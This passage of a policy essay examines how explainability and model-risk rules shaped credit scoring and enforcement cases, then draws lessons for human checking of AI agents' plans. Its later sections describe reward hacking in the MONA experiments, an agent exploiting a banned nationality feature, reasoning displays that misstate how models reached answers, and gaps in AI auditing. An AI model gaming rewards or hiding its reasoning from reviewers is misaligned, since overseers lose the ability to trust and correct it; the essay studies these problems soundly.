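The change has therefore been slow. In 2017 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates both companies, put off a decision until at least 2019 because the companies were already replacing the system they use to issue securities. Congress passed a law in 2018 that required a formal process for approving scores, and the agency issued its rule the next year. It approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 in October 2022 and aimed to finish the switch by the end of 2025, but the switch was delayed. In July 2025 the agency announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0. Classic FICO is now due for retirement in 2028, when its newest version will be more than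 twenty years old.

Fannie Mae began using trended data in its own underwriting software in 2016. The software determines whether a loan qualifies for purchase, and Fannie Mae could change it without waiting for investors and insurers. The old score remained in use where many companies had to agree on a single score.

This case shows that the continued use of an old model is not necessarily a result of explainability mandates. The alternatives were just as explainable, yet the mortgage market still took more than a decade to change. If it had been replacing an equally old scorecard with boosted trees, observers would probably have blamed the mandates for the delay. A regulator did play a part, but through its control over which score two dominant buyers would accept.

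### Whether the rules made the difference

Companies blamed slow adoption of machine learning mostly on factors other than regulation. In 2019, UK companies said the biggest constraints were internal, such as old computer systems and limited data, and did not consider regulation an unjustified barrier. In 2022 they again ranked old systems first, followed by the difficulty of fitting machine learning into business processes. Almost half said some financial regulation constrained them, and a quarter said this was because existing rules were unclear.

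By 2024, the obstacles had shifted towards the models and the people who run them. The survey asked about regulatory and other constraints separately.

| Constraint, 2024 | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness of the models | 19% | 32% | 30% |
| Too few skilled staff | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% |

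In the survey, 79 percent of companies called explainability a constraint of some size, more than named any regulation. The survey listed it separately from regulatory constraints, and a bank that couldn't explain a model to its own managers might well hesitate to lend with it even if no law required an explanation. Data protection was the most common regulatory complaint in 2024, and companies still ranked it as their largest regulatory burden in 2026. However, these replies are opinions about AI in general, and the companies gave them to their own regulators.

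Staff shortages can't be fully separated from the rules. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank needed people to challenge its boosted trees as well as people to build them. If only five people at a bank understand the method, putting two on validation leaves three to develop models. The guidance made an existing shortage worse, but a banker filling in a survey would probably still tick "insufficient talent".

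Some evidence of this comes from three discussions that the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants said risk departments' caution might be delaying AI. They suggested that the caution might come from a lack of expertise or a wish to be able to prove compliance with supervisors' expectations, but disagreed about whether it was excessive. Several participants praised the UK's model risk statement as pragmatic. The discussions covered all AI, with much attention to generative systems, so they are weak evidence about lending at best.

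The small gains from complex models probably matter most at small lenders, which make fewer than the 125,000 loans a year needed to break even in the earlier example. Supervisors add to the cost of checking a model, but a careful lender would do some of that work anyway. If the rules doubled the cost from $500,000 to $1 million, they raised the break-even point from 62,500 loans a year to 125,000, and only lenders with volumes between those two figures kept a scorecard because of the rules. In the UK's 2026 survey, the ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43 percent of the total and 62 percent of those that companies rated as highly important, which is consistent with high fixed costs.

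The rules led some lenders to give up accuracy for simpler models, but they probably weren't the main reason most lenders kept simple models. The strongest evidence of an effect is in European capital models, where banks held back from machine learning even though they used it for similar estimates elsewhere. In ordinary lending, the mandates seem to have influenced how lenders built machine learning models more than whether they built them. Lenders added constraints, bought explanation tools and in some cases started later than they otherwise would have. Judging by Koklev's tests, a lender that stopped at constrained trees gave up little accuracy. One that kept a well-made scorecard gave up somewhat more, and no survey has measured the lost profit.

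The duty to give reasons probably did not keep large lenders away from machine learning, since US card issuers adopted it while the duty was in force. The effect of the model risk guidance is less certain, because banks and nonbank lenders differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate it. The 2026 guidance allows a better test because the agencies aimed it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks with $25 billion and $35 billion have similar systems, staff and customers. If the 2011 guidance was holding banks back, those just below the line should now adopt complex credit models faster than those just above it. The change is less than eight months old, so this test needs another year or two of data, and it will require asking banks which models they use for loan decisions.

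## Examinations, penalties and failures: what checking caught and missed

A lender can buy a good explanation tool and still send applicants false reasons for its credit decisions. A survey of which tools lenders own would not reveal this, but examiners and investigators can find it because they can demand the model, the notices and the lender's own tests. A few of their cases are public.

### Reasons that nobody had tested

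In *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), the CFPB reported on its examinations of car lenders whose credit models, in some cases, used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had never tested whether their method of picking reasons out of the model gave accurate ones. Examiners told them to test and validate the method. The lenders revised their policies and sent in reports on their validation work, which examiners were still reviewing at publication.

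The CFPB said that the lenders had not done enough to rule out giving applicants false reasons, but it did not say that any applicant had received one. The risk was real because the tools that Blattner and Spiess tested often disagreed. The CFPB also did not report telling any lender to switch to a simpler model. Its examiners applied the view in its 2022 circular that a lender may use post hoc explanations if it can validate them.

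They also found that the car lenders kept any variable that appeared to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much, and had no adequate process for reviewing variables for discrimination before adding them to the models. With a thousand variables, a lender can hardly tell whether some combination of them is a proxy for race.

The examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse than white applicants under credit card lenders' models. They then used open-source software to search for fairer versions of the models, keeping the same type of algorithm and the same lending strategy. For most of the models, they found an alternative that appeared to narrow the gap meaningfully and predict about as well. The lenders had not searched adequately for such alternatives, so the examiners told them to do so, to document the business need each model served and to record why they chose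 one model over another.

The order to the card lenders would be hard to repeat today because it relied on the effects test, which the CFPB removed from Regulation B in July 2026. The agency also writes in its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* that its fair lending work has since "shifted significantly". An examiner could still object to untested reasons, but could no longer cite the withdrawn circular.

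### False reasons from a readable model

Earnest, which makes and refinances private student loans, agreed in 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations involving a much simpler model. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies.

Earnest first assessed refinancing applications with a scorecard of hand-chosen factors and weights. One factor was the cohort default rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and payment record could get different scores because their colleges had different default rates. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest removed this factor in September 2017.

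Anyone who read the scorecard would have seen that row, but the state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met fair lending rules, and the state alleged that the officer never received one. It also alleged that Earnest had designed a later model partly to reproduce the first model's decisions.

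The errors in the notices arose separately, when Earnest chose which reasons to give. Employees who refused an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that the models scored, such as college rank and degree type, so an employee whose real reason was missing picked another one. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons. When it produced nothing specific, as sometimes happened, an employee who could not see why the model had refused the applicant had to infer the reason.

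The settlement bars Earnest from using the cohort default rate or college rank. It also requires Earnest to have methods for ensuring that it uses interpretable models, a requirement in neither Regulation B nor the 2011 guidance. The settlement does not define "interpretable", so Earnest could argue that constrained boosted trees qualify. A stricter definition would not have prevented the original problem, because Earnest's scorecard would have met almost any.

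Another clause, which requires Earnest to be able to validate every reason on every notice, would have helped more. On the invented scorecard, a program could do this by recalculating the applicant's shortfalls and flagging any notice whose reasons did not match the largest ones. A missing menu entry would produce mismatches at once. Earnest must also test its models for discrimination every year, keep records of each decision for four years and report to the state annually for three years after its first compliance report.

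The claim about the cohort default rate relied partly on the federal effects test. A state bringing the same case over loans made today would need another legal basis for that claim, probably in its own law. The claim about false reasons would be just as strong.

### An answer that explained too little

A financial company in Hamburg used software that refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When they asked why, the company did not give them the information that the General Data Protection Regulation requires. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined the company €492,000, according to the office's interim review of the year, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The commissioner set a lower fine than it otherwise would have because the company cooperated and worked hard to improve its process. The company accepted the fine.

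The commissioner did not name the company or publish the real reasons for the refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the software had made a mistake. He penalised the company for failing to explain the refusals, whether or not they were justified. In a similar earlier case, Berlin's data protection authority fined an unnamed bank €300,000 for not being transparent about one automated credit card refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

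Customers usually know when an answer is inadequate, particularly if their credit is good. An applicant to Earnest who received a specific, plausible but false reason would have had no cause to ask again. European law requires lenders to answer customers' questions, which exposes silence and vagueness, but a wrong answer can go unnoticed until somebody compares it with the model.

### Permission in advance: the Upstart letter

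Upstart, an online lending company, assesses applicants for partner banks using their education and employment history as well as traditional credit data. It tried to settle its legal position before anyone challenged it. In September 2017 the CFPB issued it a no-action letter, a statement that the agency's staff did not intend to act against it over a specified practice. A second letter, dated 30 November 2020, was due to last three years.

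In the second letter, the CFPB (2020) undertook not to bring a case alleging that Upstart's model discriminated. The promise did not extend to adverse action notices, so the duty to give accurate reasons continued as before. In return, Upstart had to:

- tell the CFPB about significant changes to the model before making them
- send regular documentation and performance reports
- test the model for adverse effects and for accuracy by group
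- research less discriminatory alternatives
- compare its approvals with those of other credit models
- give the CFPB the code used to carry out this plan

The CFPB stated that the letter neither endorsed the model nor drew any conclusion about what the law meant.

The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reports that Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model and charged 16 percent lower interest rates on average. A 16 percent reduction would lower a 25 percent rate to 21 percent. The model approved applicants with FICO scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often.

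These figures came from Upstart's own simulations, which the CFPB did not repeat. The traditional model was hypothetical and lacked both machine learning and the additional data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. The published highlights also do not include repayment figures for the extra borrowers.

On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The CFPB asked for more time to review them. Upstart asked to end its no-action letter early, and the CFPB terminated it on 8 June, nearly 18 months before it was due to expire. The CFPB said in the order that it had not done the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke the law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). By then Upstart had operated under two such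 letters for almost five years.

Upstart and the CFPB explained the ending differently. Upstart stressed that the CFPB was moving away from arrangements with individual companies, and Banking Dive notes that the agency had called its letter programme ineffective a month earlier. The CFPB stressed that Upstart wanted to make changes too quickly for a proper review. Both explanations are probably true, but the conflict over speed would arise under any scheme of this kind. If a review takes six months and the lender wants to update its model every three, the lender has to wait or use an unreviewed version. A euro-area bank has to accept that wait for its capital models, but Upstart could leave its voluntary programme.

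In December 2020 Upstart agreed with two campaign groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its lending model. The firm's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no quantitative evidence that any variable was a close stand-in for race, national origin or sex. It did find that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often, and it identified an alternative that would probably have been workable and fairer. But according to Relman Colfax's page about the case, Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the firm could only recommend applying the same method to later versions.

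Upstart adopted nearly all of Relman Colfax's recommendations, but rejected the one about when a fairer model is accurate enough to replace the current one. If the current model's error were 5.00, with an uncertainty range of 4.90 to 5.10, Relman Colfax would accept a fairer model with an error of 5.05 because it falls within that range. Upstart argued that this would sacrifice too much accuracy. Relman Colfax accepted that a court might insist on equal measured performance, but warned that lenders would then rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model.

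### A risk model that passed review

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades in credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against companies defaulting. The case involved a trading model, but the 2011 guidance, then less than a year old, covered both trading and lending models.

The trades belonged to the Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's spare deposits. In January 2012 its portfolio exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose in a day, excluding the rare worst days. The breach lasted four days and was reported to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Analysts in the unit argued that the existing model overstated the risk, and in late January, during the breach, the bank hurriedly adopted a new one. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013)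 reports that the portfolio's measured risk fell by half overnight. The breach ended, and the traders kept buying. Over the quarter, the face value of their positions rose from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The new model relied on manual data entry and contained formula and calculation errors. JPMorgan's internal reviewers had noticed that the calculation ran on spreadsheets and was prone to error, but the bank used the model anyway and never automated the calculation. On 10 May, after the press had exposed the trades and the losses had grown, the bank went back to the old model.

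A spreadsheet formula is far easier to read than boosted trees, so complexity can't explain why the reviewers let the errors through. The 2011 guidance had warned against relying on a model's users to question a favourable result, and here the users needed a lower number within days. The unit's chief risk officer, who might have resisted, had been in the job for only a few weeks. When other limits were breached, he and his staff mostly criticised the measures or asked for higher limits.

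The OCC, the bank's main supervisor, missed the change too. The Subcommittee found that JPMorgan should have obtained the OCC's approval for the new model and did not. The bank mentioned the change in routine notices in January, but the OCC did not ask how the unit had halved its risk.

A correct model might not have prevented the losses. Between January and April, the unit broke its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times. By 17 April, it had exceeded one limit for 71 trading days and was more than 1,000 percent over it. In February another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual loss, but staff dismissed the figure as "garbage". Even so, the faulty model removed the one warning that had already reached the top of the bank. In January 2013 JPMorgan Chase agreed to consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC that required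 it to correct the problems.

### Why cases do not give a rate

These cases don't show how often lenders give untested reasons or whether banks' internal reviews are generally weak, because they include only the failures that somebody found. For example, if regulators bring cases against 20 lenders in a market of 1,000, the number breaking the rules would be 40 if regulators catch half of all violators and 400 if they catch one in twenty.

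The CFPB did not say how many institutions it had examined, and to protect lenders' anonymity it wrote about "institutions" in the plural even where a finding might concern only one. Orrick's *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* counts three public fair lending enforcement actions and four referrals to the Justice Department for 2024, in a country with thousands of lenders. Examiners may also choose lenders where they expect to find problems, which would make the failure rate higher among examined lenders than in the market as a whole.

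Harms that checking prevents are even less visible to the public. If a compliance officer had objected to the cohort default rate before Earnest's launch, there would have been no penalty on that point and no public record. Outsiders also can't distinguish a lender that abandoned a model it couldn't explain from one that never built the model.

Trends in the number of cases are also an unreliable measure of compliance. If US regulators bring fewer fair lending cases from 2026 onwards, the narrower rule and the CFPB's new priorities would explain the fall whether or not lenders behaved better. A regulator could measure compliance directly by sampling notices at random from many lenders and rerunning the applications through the lenders' models. None of the published cases came from an exercise like that.

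### German banks and their approved capital models

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) measures one kind of failure across many banks. It uses the German central bank's records of individual loans, mainly to companies, so its evidence does not depend on an examiner having suspected a problem.

From 2007, German banks could, with their supervisors' approval, use their own models instead of the standard method to calculate capital requirements. Because the new method was phased in, loans under it could be compared with loans still under the old method in the same economy.

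In a 2014 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues report that the banks' own estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If a bank predicted that 100 of 10,000 borrowers would default, 150 to 200 actually would. Loans made under the model-based approach also had higher default and loss rates. The largest underestimates came from the banks that gained most from them. Large banks' capital charges fell, and Behn and colleagues found that these banks expanded lending at the expense of smaller banks that had kept the standard method.

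The 2008 financial crisis, which followed soon after the change, could also explain why the models predicted too few defaults, since even a model built in good faith from calmer years' data would have done so. The crisis explains less well why errors were larger at banks that gained more from underestimating risk, unless those banks also happened to have the borrowers it hit hardest.

A bank can reduce its required capital by underestimating the probability that borrowers will default. The international formula for company loans uses the bank's estimate of that probability to calculate losses in a once-in-a-thousand-years bad year, and sets capital to cover the losses above the expected level. For a €1 million loan with a typical term, on which the bank would lose 45 percent in a default, the required capital is roughly €74,000 if the bank estimates the probability at 1 percent and about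 €92,000 if it estimates 2 percent. Across €10 billion of such loans, the lower estimate would reduce required capital by about €180 million.

Approval did not stop this, and readable models would not have either. The models were probably ones that a supervisor could follow, since banks were still avoiding machine learning for capital purposes in 2019. But a bank can bend the rule that turns points into probabilities without touching a single row of the card. On the invented scorecard, the lender assumed that a score of 200 means odds of 20 to 1. Suppose it fits that figure to good years only and gets 30 to 1:

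| Score | Estimated default risk at 20 to 1 | Estimated default risk at 30 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16.7% | 11.8% |
| 200 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The points, the ranking and the AUC are identical in both columns. A supervisor who read the scorecard line by line would find nothing wrong with it, and the bank could defend its choice of years as more representative of current conditions. Unlike applicants, who have to change their own files to game a scorecard, a bank can game its capital requirement by making a series of defensible choices that each lower it.

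A bank can also choose which assets go into which calculation. JPMorgan's investment office did this in 2012 with the models that set the capital required for its trades. Senate investigators found that one of the office's analysts pressed to sort trades into two groups in whatever way gave the lowest total capital requirement. After the analyst argued with the bank's central modelling staff, the bank let the analyst design the first split, provided that trades then stayed in their assigned groups.

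Defaults eventually show when a model underestimates risk, but a single bank may have too few to prove it. Suppose a bank has 500 loans and predicts that 1 percent, or five, will default, when the true rate is 1.5 percent. It will probably see about seven or eight defaults, which could easily happen by chance even if the model were correct. Forty such banks together have 20,000 loans and predict 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely push the total above about 230, so the actual total of about 300 would stand out. The real test is weaker because defaults cluster in recessions, but a supervisor that pools results across banks can still see a pattern that each bank's validators would reasonably attribute to chance.

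## What carries over to AI plans that people must be able to check

Researchers could show that German banks' capital models were too optimistic because thousands of borrowers eventually repaid or defaulted. An AI system that plans and acts may leave no similar record of outcomes. Suppose the invented lender tells an AI agent to recover as much money as it can from overdue loans within a year. The agent proposes to give some borrowers longer to pay, sue others, sell 3,000 loans to an outside company and end the lender's contract with its debt collector. If the agent may act only on human-checkable strategies, someone at the lender must understand and judge this plan before the agent acts on it.

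No US law requires this yet, so the right-hand column below describes how such a rule would probably work.

| | A bank's credit model | An AI system limited to checkable plans |
|---|---|---|
| What people check | One formula that scores every applicant, and the reasons for each refusal | Each plan, with the grounds for expecting it to work |
| When | Before the bank starts using the model, then through monitoring and comparison with defaults | Before the system acts, and again if it needs to depart from the plan |
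| Who checks | The bank's own validators, then examiners | Someone at the company using the system, perhaps with help from other AI; outside auditors could sample the approvals |
| Who pays | The bank, through its own staff and supervisory fees | The company using or developing the system, unless a law creates a levy |
| What happens on failure | The bank repairs, restricts or drops the model, and an examiner can insist on it | The system may not act and has to propose something else; any penalty would depend on the law |

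### What lending rules offer a drafter

Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever method they used, so the duty still applied when they moved from loan officers to scorecards and boosted trees. A rule for AI could also apply to the decision, such as when an agent proposes to sell 3,000 loans, and leave the developer free to produce the plan with any kind of network. If legislators limited the network's size or design instead, they would have to rewrite the rule whenever engineers found a better design.

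The people who check AI plans need the authority to stop one. JPMorgan's reviewers noticed in 2012 that a risk model ran on error-prone spreadsheets, and the bank used it anyway. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. None of the commitments Reuters lists gives the teams or auditors the power to stop a release. The companies made them under an accord signed at the White House in September that has no legal weight, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

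The auditors will also need access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that auditors in older industries rely heavily on it, but even the best outside assessments of AI lack it. A bank examiner can demand the whole model. The auditors' independence is another concern. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises state proposals under which developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Banks pay their own validators too, but an examiner whom the bank didn't choose can object to a lenient review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how an AI company's own auditors could oversee catastrophic risks. Without an outside supervisor, those auditors would probably depend on management's goodwill.

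Some lenders kept a complex model and explained it afterwards, and AI developers could do the same. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its reasoning models' working, while Google shows the full working in its own console but not to software that calls the model. Researchers have also found that the working a model displays sometimes differs from how it reached its answer. A rule that only required a system to display its working could therefore repeat the problem with the car lenders, which sent out reasons they had never tested.

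Banks also first used complex models for tasks where they did not have to give anyone reasons for their decisions. For AI developers, the equivalent is probably internal use. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that the most serious future risks are likely to arise when companies use their most advanced models for their own AI research. A rule that covered only products for sale would not apply to that research.

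A company loses less by restricting its AI if its competitors must follow the same rule. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a Team A whose chief executive insists on checkable steps and a Team B that builds the most powerful AI it can. Suppose each team earns $100 million a year from agents. If only Team A accepts the restriction, a third of its customers might leave for Team B, costing it $33 million. If both must accept it, customers can't switch to a better agent, and each team might lose $5 million from people who stop using agents. The shared rule removes most of Team A's reason to resist, though either team could still gain customers by secretly breaking it.

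The US model risk guidance left out nonbank lenders. A US rule on AI would have a similar gap if it left out foreign developers. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes barring cloud companies from offering a foreign model until it meets US requirements. He admits that determined individuals would still reach such models, but expects the restriction to work better on businesses, which account for most use.

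### Where the comparison breaks

The invented scorecard has four factors with three bands each, so it distinguishes only 81 kinds of applicant. A validator can therefore list every score it will ever produce, but nobody can list every plan an agent might propose. Sharma (2026) points out that bank supervisors wrote their guidance for models they regarded as simplified and relatively static. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) adds that the approach depends on a validated model giving stable results between reviews. The US agencies' 2026 guidance leaves out agentic AI.

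Plans can also be long. If each of 40 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a fault that the reviewer misses, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33 percent. Some faults arise only when steps are combined, and 40 steps make 780 pairs. For example, it may be sensible for a lender to sell 3,000 loans or to end its contract with a debt collector, but if the collector holds the payment records, a lender that does both could be selling loans that it can't document.

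The lender learns from its scorecard's mistakes because it makes 60,000 loans a year, but it may sell a large block of overdue loans only once. To be 95 percent confident that plans like this sale go disastrously wrong less than once in 300 times, it would have to carry out about 900 of them without a disaster. Even then, the evidence would be weak if the plans differed much from one another.

Mistakes in a plan can be hard to undo. A bank that finds a flaw in its scorecard can stop using it after losing money on some small loans, but it can't easily take back 3,000 loans it has sold. So comparing predictions with results, the check that worked best for complex credit models, is probably the least useful one for a plan like this.

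Some agents resemble credit models. An agent that approves refunds makes thousands of similar, low-stakes decisions, and its owner soon finds out which were wrong. Testing outcomes may be enough to check such an agent.

### Judging steps instead of results

AI researchers have approached the same problem through training. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (2022) of the research organisation Ought distinguish outcome-based systems, which developers train on whether the final results were good, from process-based systems, which developers build out of steps that people understand and supervise directly. They compare process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go on, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan.

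Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for supervising a system's process rather than its results. In long-range forecasting or policy, results arrive too late to learn from. And it may eventually become easier for a system trained on results to make them look good than to achieve good ones. The main obstacle is that developers can almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system end to end, which makes its parts unreadable. End-to-end systems replaced structured ones in computer vision and language processing this way. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that laws similar to existing algorithmic transparency rules might help process-based systems compete. Lenders' adoption of constrained trees is modest evidence for this, since the duty to give reasons influenced how they built their models.

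Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method that rests on a similar idea. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for everything that follows from it. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgment, made in advance, of how useful the step will be:

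ordinary training: credit for a step = reward now + rewards from later steps

MONA: credit for a step = reward now + overseer's forecast of the step's usefulness

Suppose the debt agent can sue early, which would recover $4 million, or send an odd sequence of letters, which would recover $10 million. The overseer expects $5 million from suing and $1 million from the letters. The agent learns to send the letters under ordinary training and to sue under MONA. If the letters worked by reminding people of debts they had forgotten, MONA costs the lender $6 million. If they worked by frightening people into paying money they didn't owe, MONA prevents the abuse without anyone having to detect it first.

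Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback and write that MONA will earn less reward "almost by definition". Their example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance.

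In one of their experiments, a language model reads a made-up loan application, rewrites it without the applicant's nationality, and accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers set the correct answers so that nationality predicted them every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted them 70 percent of the time. One applicant is a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The correct answers are to accept her and to reject an English woman with identical finances.

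The ordinarily trained agent scored higher than any agent could without using nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities. The MONA agent scored roughly as well as an agent can without using nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

Any method that obeyed the ban would have shown the same large drop between the two scores. US lenders accept the same kind of loss, since the law forbids them to use national origin however well it predicts repayment. The experiment is good evidence that MONA can enforce a ban, at least in a two-step task with artificial data. It doesn't measure how many good but unfamiliar plans MONA would rule out, which is what a drafter most needs to know.

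Measured performance can also mislead. In a programming task, the MONA agent earned less reward in training than the ordinary agent but wrote better code, judging by held-out tests.

MONA removes only the incentive for harmful plans that need several steps, so the overseer still has to judge each step correctly. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They designed MONA for systems far more capable than those of early 2025. They advised against using it on the early 2025 systems, whose mistakes they thought people could still catch.

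### What readable reasoning costs

The accuracy gap in credit is small, but the gaps measured in language models vary much more.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies a training game that uses school maths problems. One model solves a problem and writes out its working, a weaker model judges whether the solution is right, and training rewards the first model for being both correct and convincing. Researchers introduced this version of the game in 2024 and found that it produced much less accurate models than training for correctness alone. They called the lost accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee found an even larger loss, then removed it by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form the judge could check.

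In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write reasoning that other models could continue from partway through to reach the same answer. Training for this alone lowered average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in one model and 2.2 in another. Combining it with separate training on correct answers raised average accuracy above its original level in both models, but by less than training for correct answers alone.

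| Experiment | Accuracy when trained only to be correct | Accuracy when also trained to be checkable |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 original, school maths | 80% | 60% |
| Kim and Lee, one model does both jobs | 57.0% | 22.3% |
| Kim and Lee, a second model rewrites the solution | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues, Qwen3, combined method | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues, Phi-4, combined method | 54.6% | 53.0% |

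(The last two rows are averages over four sets of reasoning questions.)

The 22.3 percent probably exaggerates the problem. Kim and Lee used a small model from 2023, and they suspect that it did badly partly because it had to write its solution without reasoning first. The 56.9 percent may be too encouraging, because Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow.

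The reasoning in the other experiment also remained incomplete. Sivakumaran and colleagues put hints into questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On one set of questions, the combined method raised the share of these cases in which Qwen3 mentioned the hint from 57 to 59 percent. Training directly to increase this share raised it to 71 percent, but accuracy fell from 31 to 26 percent.

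Supervising steps can also improve performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that an automatic grader trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI did not know how far this would hold outside mathematics.

Kim and Lee's second model works much like a post hoc explanation tool, but this is less of a problem for plans than for refusals. A refused applicant needs the reasons the lender actually used, whereas someone reviewing a plan needs to know whether the plan is good. If the agent has to carry out the plan as written, the reviewer can judge the plan without knowing how the agent arrived at it, and can later check the agent's actions against it.

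Byrnes doubts that reviewers could do this well enough. He thinks requiring checkable steps may not hold back existing AI and may even help it, but he expects the penalty to become "super high" as AI approaches the ability to transform the economy. In his example, an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but a reviewer who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from a thousand similar proposals without redoing much of the work, and training only on the reviewer's approval wouldn't teach the system to prefer it. Byrnes adds that his objections may have good answers that he hasn't found.

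In school maths, by contrast, a reviewer can check each line using only what is on the page. The experiments therefore probably understate how much is lost by requiring long plans in unfamiliar fields to be checkable. Credit is an even worse guide to that loss, because a loan officer already understands every fact on a scorecard.

### Proposals to supervise AI developers like banks

Several writers want to regulate AI developers with methods from finance, though they borrow more from general bank supervision than from the rules on models. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes a permanent team of supervisors for each leading developer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies, and the essay counts only three to six US companies at the forefront of AI. Supervisors would first review a company's process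 for managing risk, then investigate further where necessary, for instance by trying to reproduce a surprising safety test result. In finance, the supervised companies normally pay for this work through fees.

The essay acknowledges that AI has no agreed measure of risk like those in banking, and that supervisors who work closely with a company may come to share its outlook. Peter Wills, whose work it builds on, argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would work, and that frontier AI is such a case. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes a version in which the law could forbid companies from using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model unless they accepted supervision. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, likewise suggests regulating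 the large companies that develop AI, as US law often does with companies in financial services and insurance, instead of particular models or uses.

Thomas models his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Membership would be compulsory for frontier developers. Examiners would audit them from the selection of training data onwards, and models that developers used only internally would also have to pass safety tests. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines mostly to the government. Thomas expects developers to want their rivals examined, because different rules are expensive for different developers.

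*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes adapting the buffers and stress tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to the AI that developers use internally. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Jay Clayton, who leads the US government's AI task force, has also pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry. But the same article reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

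These proposals focus mainly on supervising companies and testing models, rather than on whether people can check an agent's plans. They would, however, create supervisors who could enforce a rule that people must be able to check those plans.

### For and against a simplicity rule

A simplicity rule would forbid an AI system from acting on any plan that a qualified person couldn't follow and judge. The best argument for it is that reviewers often don't know which part of a plan is dangerous. In the theory of credit regulation, a ban can work better than a targeted check when the regulator doesn't know where to look. The damage may also be permanent. Suppose an unreadable plan would earn $1 million more than the best readable one, and a disaster would cost $300 million. The rule is worth having if the chance of disaster is above one in 300. To rule out a chance that high from experience,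 a company would need 900 trouble-free plans.

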